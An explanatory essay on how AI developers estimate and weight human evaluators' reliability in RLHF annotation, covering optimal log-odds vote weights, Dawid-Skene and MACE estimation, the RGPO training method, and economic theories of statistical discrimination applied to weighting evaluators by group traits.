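# Predicting how reliable evaluators are from their group traits, and what it costs in fairness

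## What it means to predict an evaluator's reliability

Developers of AI systems pay evaluators to judge texts, images or AI answers, and use those judgements to train or check the systems. Researchers also call these people annotators, raters, labellers or crowd workers. Some evaluators judge better than others, so developers try to predict each one's reliability, which means estimating how often that person will judge correctly on questions nobody has checked yet. They can base the estimate on the person's past answers or on traits the person shares with others, such as age, a pharmacy licence or a habit of answering very quickly. People disagree about whether such traits should decide how much someone's judgement counts.

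### From a judgement to a chatbot

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text by training on a huge body of writing. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful or safe, so developers train it further. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that evaluators prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Evaluators rank alternative answers to the same prompt. If several people ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to build a second program, the reward model, which can score any answer, including ones no human has seen. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

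The reward model usually rests on a simple assumption about how people choose, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out. Every answer has a hidden quality score $r$, and the chance that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and if A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time. The developer looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The formula doesn't include who made each choice. But evaluators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can bias the scores and therefore the finished chatbot.

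People also judge finished models. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected work tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare unlabelled pieces of work, some by humans and some by AI models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Suppose a laboratory pays 1,000 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers. Some pairs concern drug doses. In one, a child weighs 20 kg, the doctor has prescribed 15 mg per kilogram, and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml. One answer gives the dose as 12.5 ml and the other as 7.5 ml. In other pairs, a user asks whether a joke about pilgrims demeans their religion. One answer condemns the joke, and the other treats it as affectionate teasing. The laboratory knows a good deal about the people it pays, and it wants one verdict per pair.

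### Why evaluators disagree

An evaluator can get the syrup question wrong by rushing, or because they never learnt to convert milligrams to millilitres. Nearly all of the disagreement would disappear if evaluators were skilled and careful, because the question has one correct answer, 12.5 ml.

Other disagreements persist even when evaluators are careful. Sometimes the text leaves out information the evaluator needs. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a slur that members of the insulted group have reclaimed. Whether a sentence containing it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the evaluator may be unable to find out. The instructions can also be vague, and some answers depend on the evaluator's own beliefs and experience, as with the pilgrim joke. A contested item is a question on which careful evaluators disagree because of their values, experience or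 social position.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They identified five sources of problems in annotation: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Each can appear as a mismatch with a supposed right answer, but each needs a different fix; for example, retraining an evaluator doesn't help when a question lacks context.

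In general chat, plain error probably explains only a minority of the disagreements between evaluators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public collections of human preferences, where over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than 25% of those cases. A laboratory that treated every minority vote in such data as a mistake would be wrong most of the time. Error presumably explains a very different share of disagreements about dose arithmetic.

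It also matters whether people differ at random or in a pattern, a distinction that *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses in classifying disagreement. Having more people answer tends to cancel out random slips but not patterned differences. A fact about a person could help predict only the patterned differences.

### Reliability needs a right answer

An evaluator's reliability is the probability that they give the correct judgement on a given kind of question. For evaluator $i$ and question kind $k$:

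$$p_{ik} = P(i \text{ judges correctly} \mid \text{the question is of kind } k)$$

The $k$ is there because the same person may be excellent at doses and poor at French grammar. The laboratory estimates $p_{ik}$ with gold questions, which have known answers and are used to test evaluators. Someone who gets 92 of 100 gold questions on doses right has an estimated reliability of 92% on doses.

"Reliability" has a different meaning in measurement theory. Harvey and colleagues explain that a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result and valid if it is correct, so the probability defined above is closer to validity. They draw this distinction because annotation teams often treat agreement between evaluators as proof of quality, even though a whole team can misread the instructions in the same way.

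The graders in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time, but we can't tell from that rate alone whether they disagreed because they made errors or because they had different preferences. If every comparison had a right answer and only two possible verdicts, and all graders erred independently and equally often, 71% agreement would mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time. If there was no single right answer, the same rate could come from professionals who made no mistakes but wanted different things from a slide deck. The graders did weigh style, format and aesthetics along with correctness.

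The definition doesn't work for the joke about pilgrims, because the joke has no correct answer. The laboratory can use its own answer as the gold answer, but then the score measures how closely an evaluator agrees with the laboratory's staff. OpenAI did this openly when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and, on Coyne's account, they applied a soft cut-off to applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne calls this the extension model, because evaluators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Evaluators can instead supply evidence about a fact, or they can stand in for the public and have some authority to settle the matter. Gold answers from the designers suit the extension model, and checks on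 agreement suit both extension and factual evidence. Neither check makes sense for evaluators chosen to represent a population whose members disagree.

Even for doses, the right answer isn't available for every item. Harvey and colleagues point out in a footnote that if it were, nobody would need evaluators. The laboratory therefore measures people on the few questions it can check and assumes that the result carries over to the rest.

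### Traits and track records

A trait is something the laboratory knows about an evaluator before it has checked any of that person's judgements. Demographic traits include age, sex, nationality, religion and first language. Credentials are degrees, licences, job titles and years of experience. Behavioural traits are work habits, such as the time spent on each question or a tendency to pick whichever answer is on the left.

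A track record consists of the evaluator's own past answers to questions whose correct answers are known. The distinction between track records and traits is a little fuzzy, since a trait such as a pharmacy licence partly summarises exams that somebody else marked. Agreement with colleagues does not count as a track record, though people often mistake it for one. It compares the evaluator with a consensus label, which is the answer that most evaluators gave or that a statistical model infers from their agreement, so a person who is right when the majority is wrong will look bad.

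In 2025 and 2026, companies that hire evaluators rely heavily on credentials. Mercor, a start-up that supplies human judgements and other training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes how one contractor joined Mercor. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked her about her CV, and the job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. OpenAI required the professionals it recruited for *GDPval* to have at least four years in their occupation (the average was 14) and a CV showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass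 a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

Other projects rely on tests. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, chose its external evaluators from 70 applications by their consistency with gold-standard evaluations, the clarity of their reasons and their knowledge of the field. Many suppliers mix the two approaches. The vendors that vetted experts for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) combined skill assessments and interviews with a review of past employers and seniority. DataAnnotation's *How to Get Premium Data Annotation Jobs That Pay Premium Rates* argues that credentials can correlate poorly with performance, and mentions computer science PhDs who write terrible code. DataAnnotation sells test-based screening, so it has an interest in this claim, but evidence could settle it.

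A test creates a short track record in one sitting. DataAnnotation allows one attempt at its starter assessment. *Show off your skills*, a guide from another supplier, Mindrift, says that assessments are unpaid and that there is generally no second try. Suppose the imagined laboratory sets 20 gold questions on doses and admits anyone who gets at least 15 right. An applicant whose true reliability is 85% will fail about one time in fifteen, and one whose true reliability is 65% will pass about one time in four.

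*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and found little about how they select and train evaluators, or how evaluators' backgrounds might affect the data. OpenAI did describe the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT (about half of them in South-East Asia, three-quarters under 35), and Google mentions diversity of age, gender and ethnicity as an aim for some projects. These descriptions and aims don't predict who judges well. However, Liu and colleagues cite statistical work that models an evaluator's reliability as a function of demographic or background information.

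### Five uses of a prediction

Recruiting is the most visible use. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA recruited over 6,400 evaluators from 77 countries and regions. They required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for work in other languages.

Excluding evaluators means removing people who are already in the pool. On a Thursday night in September 2025, xAI gave its annotation staff tests in areas like coding, finance and medicine, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The next night it began laying people off by email, saying it wanted more specialists and fewer generalists. It reportedly laid off at least 500 people, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. It is unclear how far the test results determined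 who lost their jobs.

A laboratory can also keep an evaluator but change their reliability weight, the number that sets how much their judgement counts when it is combined with others. Developers can do this without calling it weighting. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements of each pair of answers, on a scale from −3 to 3, and averaged the three that agreed most, which gave every discarded judgement a weight of zero. They also dropped any pair on which even those three differed by more than two points, reasoning that it was too subjective or that evaluators had missed something. Agreement on the remaining pairs was very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which they attributed partly to this filtering. In the imagined laboratory, this rule would keep most of the syrup questions and remove many of the jokes.

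In 2022, by Chalkidis's account, Anthropic by contrast did not filter workers on agreement and treated all the comparisons it kept as "of equal weight". However, it had recruited workers with a special qualification on Amazon's crowd-work marketplace and screened for the most prolific of them, so the equal weighting applied only to workers it had already selected. Public documents from Anthropic and OpenAI do not show whether either company weights evaluators differently today.

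Routing sends each question to the people most likely to answer it well, so pharmacists get questions about syrup doses and other people get questions about French grammar. DataAnnotation describes matching workers to tasks by tiers of expertise. An evaluator whom the laboratory steers away from dose questions can still earn money on others, so that person loses less income from a mistaken prediction than they would if they were excluded.

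Auditors use the prediction to choose which evaluators' finished work to recheck. A laboratory with few reviewers might start with the evaluators it predicts are least reliable. Unlike excluding an evaluator, rechecking their work also produces new evidence about them, which can correct the prediction.

### Errors in both directions

Ignoring reliability can make the combined judgement less accurate. If a pharmacist who gets 95% of dose questions right votes with two people who get 60% right, and the three err independently, the majority is right about 82% of the time. The pharmacist's answer alone would be more accurate. Polling several hundred people would largely solve the problem, but developers typically buy only three to five judgements per question.

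Weighting evaluators by track record works only for those who have one. If a pharmacist joined this morning, her answers count for nothing until she has worked through enough gold questions, which have known answers. Her licence is evidence about her reliability that is available immediately. Ignoring it wastes good judgement and excludes her for longer.

The same reasoning works against other people. Suppose evaluators without a health qualification get 70% of dose questions right on average, but one of them, a man who left school at sixteen and has measured out his daughter's epilepsy medicine twice a day for nine years, would get 97% right. A weight computed from the credential treats him as a 70% evaluator, so worse answers can outweigh his correct ones. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating individuals differently because their group membership is evidence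 about a quality that nobody can observe directly. The arithmetic would be the same if the weight were based on nationality or first language, although most people would find the result much harder to accept. On dose questions, he can prove the laboratory wrong if it gives him enough gold questions to answer. He can't do that if the laboratory applies the same low weight to the joke about pilgrims.

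## How much each judgement should count

Even if the laboratory knows exactly how reliable each evaluator is on dose questions, it still has to turn those percentages into reliability weights. When a question has two possible answers and one of them is right, the best way to do this gives evaluators equal weights only if they are equally reliable.

### The best weights for a question with a right answer

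A nurse gets 90% of dose questions right, and two students each get 60% right. They must choose between 12.5 ml and 7.5 ml, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If each has one vote, the majority is right when the nurse and at least one student are right (0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756), or when the nurse is wrong and both students are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036), for a total of 79.2%. As with the pharmacist earlier, the best evaluator would do better alone, at 90%.

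To find better weights, call the answers A and B and suppose that they are equally likely before anyone votes. An evaluator with reliability $p_i$ votes for the right answer with probability $p_i$ and for the wrong one with probability $1-p_i$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that A is right, once the votes are in, are

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{votes})}{P(B\mid \text{votes})}=\prod_{i\ \text{voted}\ A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\ \prod_{i\ \text{voted}\ B}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

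Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each vote for A adds $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$ and each vote for B subtracts it. A is the likelier answer exactly when the sum is positive, and no rule can beat choosing the likelier answer. The best weight is therefore

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Nitzan and Paroush proved this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), credit Shapley with an earlier proof, from 1979.

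With natural logarithms, the nurse's weight is 2.20 and each student's is 0.41. The students together have only 0.81, so the nurse's vote alone decides the verdict, which is right 90% of the time. The students' votes still affect how sure the laboratory should be. The probability that she is right is 95% if both agree with her and 80% if both disagree. Six students would all have to vote against her to overrule her. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and someone who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so that person's vote counts against the answer they chose.

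When votes are weighted by reliability, often no single person decides the outcome. Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time and either of the best two alone is right 90% of the time, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The two strong members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

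A person's weight depends only on their own reliability, so the laboratory can calculate it once and keep it whoever else answers the question. Their influence also depends on who else is in the group. In a group whose members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the third member decides alone. If the first improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule, even though the third member's weight hasn't changed.

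The theorem needs a few conditions. If one answer is likelier at the outset, the laboratory adds the logarithm of those starting odds to the sum and leaves the weights unchanged. It is harder to meet the condition that everyone pursues the same goal, as Nitzan and Paroush assume. Evaluators judging the joke about pilgrims may not. Where no answer is correct, Shapley and Grofman suggest defining "correct" as whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. The theorem then applies again, but "reliable" now means usually siding with the majority, and an evaluator who usually sides with the minority gets a negative weight.

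The laboratory also has to estimate $p_i$, and when $p_i$ is near 0 or 1, small errors in the estimate change the weight a lot. A person who is right 80% of the time will get ten gold questions out of ten about one time in nine. Their estimated reliability is then 100%, so their weight is infinite and they overrule everybody. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, prefer a steadier weight, the estimated reliability minus the chance of guessing right. That gives the nurse 0.4 and the students 0.1 each, so she still decides. Li and Liu also studied which workers to hire after a ten-question test, using a score that is lower when the estimate of a worker's reliability is uncertain. In a simulation with 31 workers, their method always chose fewer than ten, and it was more accurate than hiring as many of the top scorers as the budget allowed.

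### When evaluators share their mistakes

The log-odds formula treats every vote as independent evidence. If six students independently disagree with the nurse, they are right with probability 56%. But if five of them copied the sixth, the six votes amount to one student's opinion, and the nurse is right with probability 86%. Each student's reliability is 60% in both cases, so the laboratory can't distinguish them using individual track records. It could do so by giving several people the same gold questions and checking whether they make the same mistakes.

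Besides copying, Nitzan and Paroush, in *The significance of independent decisions* (1984), list similar training, influential leaders and pressure to conform as causes of dependence between judgements. They show that people who merely follow others should get no weight, while those they follow keep their usual log-odds weights. They also prove that, if everyone's skill stays the same, no pattern of following can beat independent voting with the best weights. They use this to argue for secret ballots, and it is also a reason for an annotation team to hide colleagues' answers until everyone has voted.

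Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting people into blocs whose members' judgements are linked, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as if it were one voter. This usually works well if links between blocs are weak.

Sometimes no set of weights gives the best rule. In another of their examples, one of three people is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. This could happen in the laboratory if one evaluator in every three received faulty instructions. A person picked at random is therefore right 60% of the time, so the formula gives all three the same weight, and the majority is right 81% of the time. A rule that follows the majority when the vote splits two to one, but rejects the answer when all three agree, is right 82% of the time, because a unanimous group must be wrong. The case is contrived, and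 the more common problem is surely shared mistakes that make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Gold questions are expensive, and evaluators answer far more questions that nobody has checked. The laboratory would like to learn from those answers too, but the task seems circular, because it needs the right answers to judge which evaluators are reliable, and it needs to know which evaluators are reliable to work out the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) found a way to do this while working on errors in patient records, and described it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*.

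Their model gives each evaluator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each possible answer for each possible true answer. It can therefore record that someone spots overdoses well but often calls a safe dose dangerous. The calculation starts from provisional answers, such as the majority vote on each question, and then alternates between two steps:

1. It takes the current answers as given and estimates each evaluator's confusion matrix.
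2. It takes those matrices as given and recalculates how likely each answer is to be right on every question, by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the current estimates are 90% for the nurse and 60% for each student, and on one question she chooses A while they both choose B. The second step gives A a probability of 80%. On the next round, the first step credits the nurse with 0.8 of a correct answer on that question and each student with 0.2. It adds up these credits over all the questions to get new reliabilities, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle. No round makes the observed votes less probable under the model. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than those close to it without being the best overall.

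The method needs enough overlap between evaluators. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers rather than two, because the agreement rate between two fallible observers alone doesn't show how often each is wrong.

Even with plenty of data, the votes fit the solution and its mirror image equally well. The mirror image swaps all the inferred answers and turns every 90% accurate evaluator into a 10% accurate one. Only the assumption that most people do better than chance rules it out. The standard model also assumes that evaluators err independently once the true answer is fixed, so a group of evaluators who copy each other will look highly reliable. Like any consensus label, the inferred answers can be wrong wherever most of the team is wrong.

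*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a simpler model for cheap online annotation, where some workers click through tasks to maximise their pay. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that each evaluator $j$ tries on any question with probability $\theta_j$ and gives the right answer whenever they try. Otherwise, they choose according to a fixed habit unrelated to the question, such as always picking the option on the left. An evaluator who tries 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin between two options is right 90% of the time.

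Hovy and colleagues admit that people who try don't always succeed, but they accept this simplification because it leaves fewer quantities to estimate and focuses the model on answers unrelated to the truth. As a result, the model counts honest mistakes and careful dissent as lapses in effort.

They tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied correct answers. The better version's estimates of $\theta_j$ correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91 on all three, while workers' rates of agreement with one another correlated with it at between 0.73 and 0.81. The final labels improved less over majority voting. Accuracy rose from 90% to 93% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 93% to 94% on a task about the order of events. On the third task both methods reached 99%, since nearly all workers were right anyway. MACE had a clearer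 advantage on artificial data in which the researchers made most workers unreliable. However, when unreliable workers formed a large majority, the version that had been best at identifying good workers did worse than the plainer one, because its built-in assumptions about workers no longer held.

These experts' answers make the MACE results unusually informative, because many projects that infer reliability have nothing comparable to check it against. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models understand emotion, estimates a separate reliability for each evaluator on each aspect of emotion. It starts with a prior that puts the average evaluator at about 83%, and cautions that the resulting number is a model estimate and not "an independent empirical accuracy measure".

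### Reliability as a slope

So far an evaluator has had one reliability for all dose questions, but some comparisons are easier than others. Preference learning handles this with a parameter called $\beta$. It multiplies the gap between the two quality scores in the choice formula introduced earlier:

$$P(i \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_i(r_A-r_B)}}$$

An evaluator with $\beta=0$ chooses at random, and with $\beta=1$ the formula reduces to the earlier one. If A scores one point higher, increasing $\beta$ from 1 to 3 raises the chance of choosing it from 73% to about 95%. Researchers call $\beta$ the rationality parameter, though it measures only how consistently a person chooses the higher-scoring answer.

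The formula implies that an evaluator's log-odds of picking the better answer equal $\beta_i$ times the gap. On a pair with a gap of one point, the nurse's 90% accuracy corresponds to $\beta=2.20$ and a student's 60% to $\beta=0.41$, which equal their log-odds weights. If the gap is two points, the nurse is right 99% of the time and the student 69%, but the ratio of their weights stays the same.

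Developers usually give everyone the same $\beta$, and according to *PEBS* (2026), the resulting reward model fits an average evaluator who may not exist. Estimating a separate $\beta$ for each person takes some care because the votes depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the score gap, so doubling $\beta$ and halving all the scores leaves the votes unchanged. The procedure in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) therefore first recovers only the product of each person's $\beta$ and preferences, and needs a further step to separate them. If everyone shares the same quality scores, the laboratory can fix one person's $\beta$ and measure the others against it.

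A person's $\beta$ may also change with the subject. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) treats $\beta$ as a function of both the evaluator and the question, and a training system must learn this function during training.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and set $\beta$ for each judgement. A language model estimates the probability that the evaluator's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, such as letting a first impression outweigh later evidence, and a high probability lowers $\beta$. An evaluator who avoids the bias keeps a high $\beta$ on the same question. In their tests, chatbots trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained without the adjustment. However, the researchers simulated the human judgements, typically with three biased choices for every unbiased one, and used questions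 for which they already knew or could construct an unbiased answer.

A higher $\beta$ doesn't always make a person more useful to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two options of nearly equal value. A perfectly consistent evaluator always picks the better one, so the system learns the order but nothing about the size of the gap. A less consistent evaluator sometimes picks the other, and how often this happens shows that the gap is small. This matters for reward models, which must estimate how much better one answer is than another. Inferring the gap this way requires knowing each person's $\beta$ in advance, as the paper assumes, since otherwise frequent slips could mean either a small gap or a careless evaluator.

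### From votes to training loss

In July 2026 Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used estimated reliabilities in training a chatbot. They call their method Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They object that ordinary training treats a pair on which evaluators split three to two exactly like one on which all five agreed.

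RGPO first reduces each judgement to a vote for A, a vote for B, or a tie. It then runs the Dawid–Skene procedure, which estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each evaluator and, for each pair, the probability that the true preference is A, B, or a tie. If a tie is the most probable, RGPO excludes the pair from training.

An evaluator's reliability score $q_j$ is the average of the three diagonal entries of their matrix. If someone votes correctly on 60% of the pairs where A is truly better, 80% of true ties and 70% of the pairs where B is truly better, their score is 0.70. Ties therefore count for a third of the score, however rare they are. An evaluator who always picks a winner can't score above 0.67, even if they are right on every pair that has one.

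The next step measures how far the reliable evaluators agree on a pair. RGPO sets aside the tie votes, gives each remaining evaluator a share proportional to $q_j$, and adds up the shares behind each answer to get $P_A$ and $P_B$. The consistency weight is one minus the entropy of that split:

$$s=1+P_A\log_2 P_A+P_B\log_2 P_B$$

The score $s$ is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the shares divide evenly. A final formula, $\tilde{s}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\right)$, narrows its range. With five equally reliable evaluators and the default $\lambda=1$, the weights are as follows.

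| Vote | Consistency weight $s$ | Weight in training $\tilde{s}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

A split pair that survives the removal of ties thus keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

This number then multiplies the pair's contribution to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In the main version, Huang and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot straight from the comparisons without building a reward model:

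$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{s}\,\log\sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing answers to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot in training gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a fixed reference copy, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the choice formula. The loss falls as the chatbot shifts towards the winner and away from the loser. The constant $\tau$ controls how far it may drift from the reference copy. (Huang and colleagues write it as $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with an evaluator's reliability.)

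All of this assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference. Huang and colleagues state this assumption openly and acknowledge that open-ended tasks rarely have a single correct response. They defend it by saying that the hidden preference "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and serves as a statistical summary of conflicting votes. That is a reasonable way to justify the calculation, but it changes what $q_j$ means. If the hidden preference is only a summary, $q_j$ measures how closely an evaluator matches that summary, and their term "accuracy" is hard to justify. In one of their examples, which asks for good ways to keep food warm, two evaluators preferred one list of tips and two preferred the other, and RGPO labelled the first list as preferred.

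They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two collections of judgements about helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 evaluators, some of them experts. The other has 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, a predecessor of the NVIDIA collection described earlier. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its evaluators, so the researchers treated everyone listed first as one person, everyone listed second as another, and so on up to six. They report that these stand-ins differ systematically in how they score, but concede that this may add noise. Any gain on HelpSteer2 is therefore weak evidence that knowing which evaluators are reliable helps.

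The researchers combined RGPO with three training methods and measured how often the resulting chatbots beat older GPT-4 models on two standard benchmarks. With RGPO, 32 of the 36 scores rose and 4 fell, and 15 of the rises were statistically significant. When Llama was trained with DPO on MultiPref, adding RGPO raised its win rate on the harder benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. Ten of the 15 significant gains came with SimPO, a training method that was unstable without RGPO. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone cut Llama's win rate on the other benchmark from 31.6% before training to 12.3%. Adding RGPO brought it back up to 25.6%. That was still below the starting rate, but the model exceeded its starting rate once the benchmark corrected for answer length.

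It isn't clear how much of the gain came from weighting people. RGPO raised the share of pairs classed as ties, and so left out of training, from about 12% to 29% on MultiPref and to 32% on HelpSteer2. Removing the Dawid–Skene step hurt results more than removing the consistency weights. Discarding judgements that evaluators said they were unsure about or had guessed helped less than RGPO did, but this removed only 4% of the judgements, while RGPO dropped an extra 17% of all the pairs. A closer test would drop the same number of split pairs without estimating anyone's reliability.

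Estimated reliability on MultiPref averaged 0.65, and most evaluators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few fell below 0.4, and Huang and colleagues found that most of these had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. Their low scores reflected a shortage of data more than poor judgement, yet RGPO gives a newcomer with a score of 0.35 half the weight of an evaluator with 0.70.

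## What a group average adds to a person's own record

The laboratory can combine a newcomer's few answers with what it knows about people like her, instead of giving her a low weight until her track record is longer. Economists worked out how to do this in the 1970s, while trying to explain why black workers and women in the United States earned less than white men.

### A score pulled towards the group average

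Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, imagined an employer who can't see how skilled an applicant is, but can see a test score and the applicant's group. The score equals true skill plus random error. In the laboratory, the skill is an evaluator's reliability on dose questions, and the score is the share of gold questions they got right. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's best estimate as

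$$\hat q=\gamma\,y+(1-\gamma)\,\alpha,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(u)}$$

Here $y$ is the person's score, $\alpha$ is their group's average, $\operatorname{Var}(q)$ is the variance of true skill within the group, and $\operatorname{Var}(u)$ is the variance of the test's random error. $\gamma$ is 1 if the test has no error, so the group average has no effect on the estimate, and 0 if the test is pure noise, so everyone in the group gets the same estimate.

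A test of ten gold questions is noisy. For someone who is right 80% of the time, chance gives the score a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If true reliability within each group also has a standard deviation of 13 points, then $\gamma$ is one half, and the estimate lies midway between the person's score and the group average.

*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes two cases from Phelps in which people with the same score are treated differently. In one, the group averages differ. Say evaluators with a health qualification average 80% on dose questions and those without one average 70%. Two people, one from each group, each get nine out of ten right. The laboratory estimates that the one with the qualification is 85% reliable and the one without is 80% reliable.

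In the other case the averages are equal, but the test is noisier for one group. Fang and Moro mention language barriers as a possible reason. Suppose native and non-native speakers of English both average 80% on dose questions, but awkward wording doubles the standard deviation of the error for non-native speakers, which lowers their $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.2. If a native and a non-native speaker both score 90%, their estimates are 85% and 82%, respectively. If both score 60%, the estimates are 70% and 76%. Being in the noisier group therefore lowers the estimates of strong performers and raises those of weak performers.

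A constant error would do less harm. As Aigner and Cain point out, if the wording lowers every non-native speaker's score by five points, the employer can add five points back. The employer can't make this correction when the error affects only some of them.

Phelps mostly assumed that ability varied more among black applicants, which would make a test more informative about them. Aigner and Cain found this unappealing and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted college grades less well for black students than for white ones.

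### Equal averages, unequal chances

In the language example, the estimates for both groups still average 80%, because the gains and losses cancel out. Onuchic (2023) notes in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* that this holds however noisy the test is. As long as the employer uses the evidence correctly, a group's average estimate equals its true average. If pay is proportional to the estimate, the two groups' average pay is therefore equal too.

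A cut-off breaks this balance. Suppose the laboratory admits only people with an estimate of at least 85%. If skill and error follow the normal curve, it admits about 29% of native speakers and 19% of non-native speakers, although the two groups are equally reliable. The test is noisier for non-native speakers, so their estimates stay closer to 80% and fewer of them reach 85%. In an extreme example from Aigner and Cain, the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other, and the employer hires only people whose estimates are above the overall average. The employer then hires half of the first group and nobody from the second.

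The effect reverses when the cut-off is low. At a cut-off of 75%, the laboratory would admit 71% of native speakers and 81% of non-native speakers. Noise therefore hurts a group most when recruiters choose only a few of many applicants. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch in which employers see more signals about one group than the other. As the number of applicants per job grows, the probability that the group with more signals gets every job approaches one.

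Log-odds weights also favour the group with the better test. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are right 90% of the time and half are right 70% of the time. If one group has a perfect test, its members get weights of 2.20 or 0.85, which average 1.52. If the other group's test is worthless, all its members get an estimate of 80% and a weight of 1.39. Onuchic shows this more generally for wages. When pay rises ever more steeply with the estimate, the group with the more informative test earns more on average. The laboratory can make better use of people it can tell apart, so it isn't making a mistake. But the group with the worse test has less say, and a better test would fix that.

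Aigner and Cain add that employers may dislike uncertainty. Such an employer subtracts a penalty from each estimate, in proportion to the variance that remains after the test:

$$\hat q-k\operatorname{Var}(q\mid y),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(q\mid y)=\operatorname{Var}(q)(1-\gamma)$$

In the language example, the remaining variance is about 85 squared points for native speakers and 135 for non-native speakers. With $k=0.04$, the penalties are 3.4 and 5.4 points, so every non-native speaker loses two more points than a native speaker with the same estimate. The hiring score that Li and Liu studied could have a similar effect, because it is lower for workers whose reliability is uncertain.

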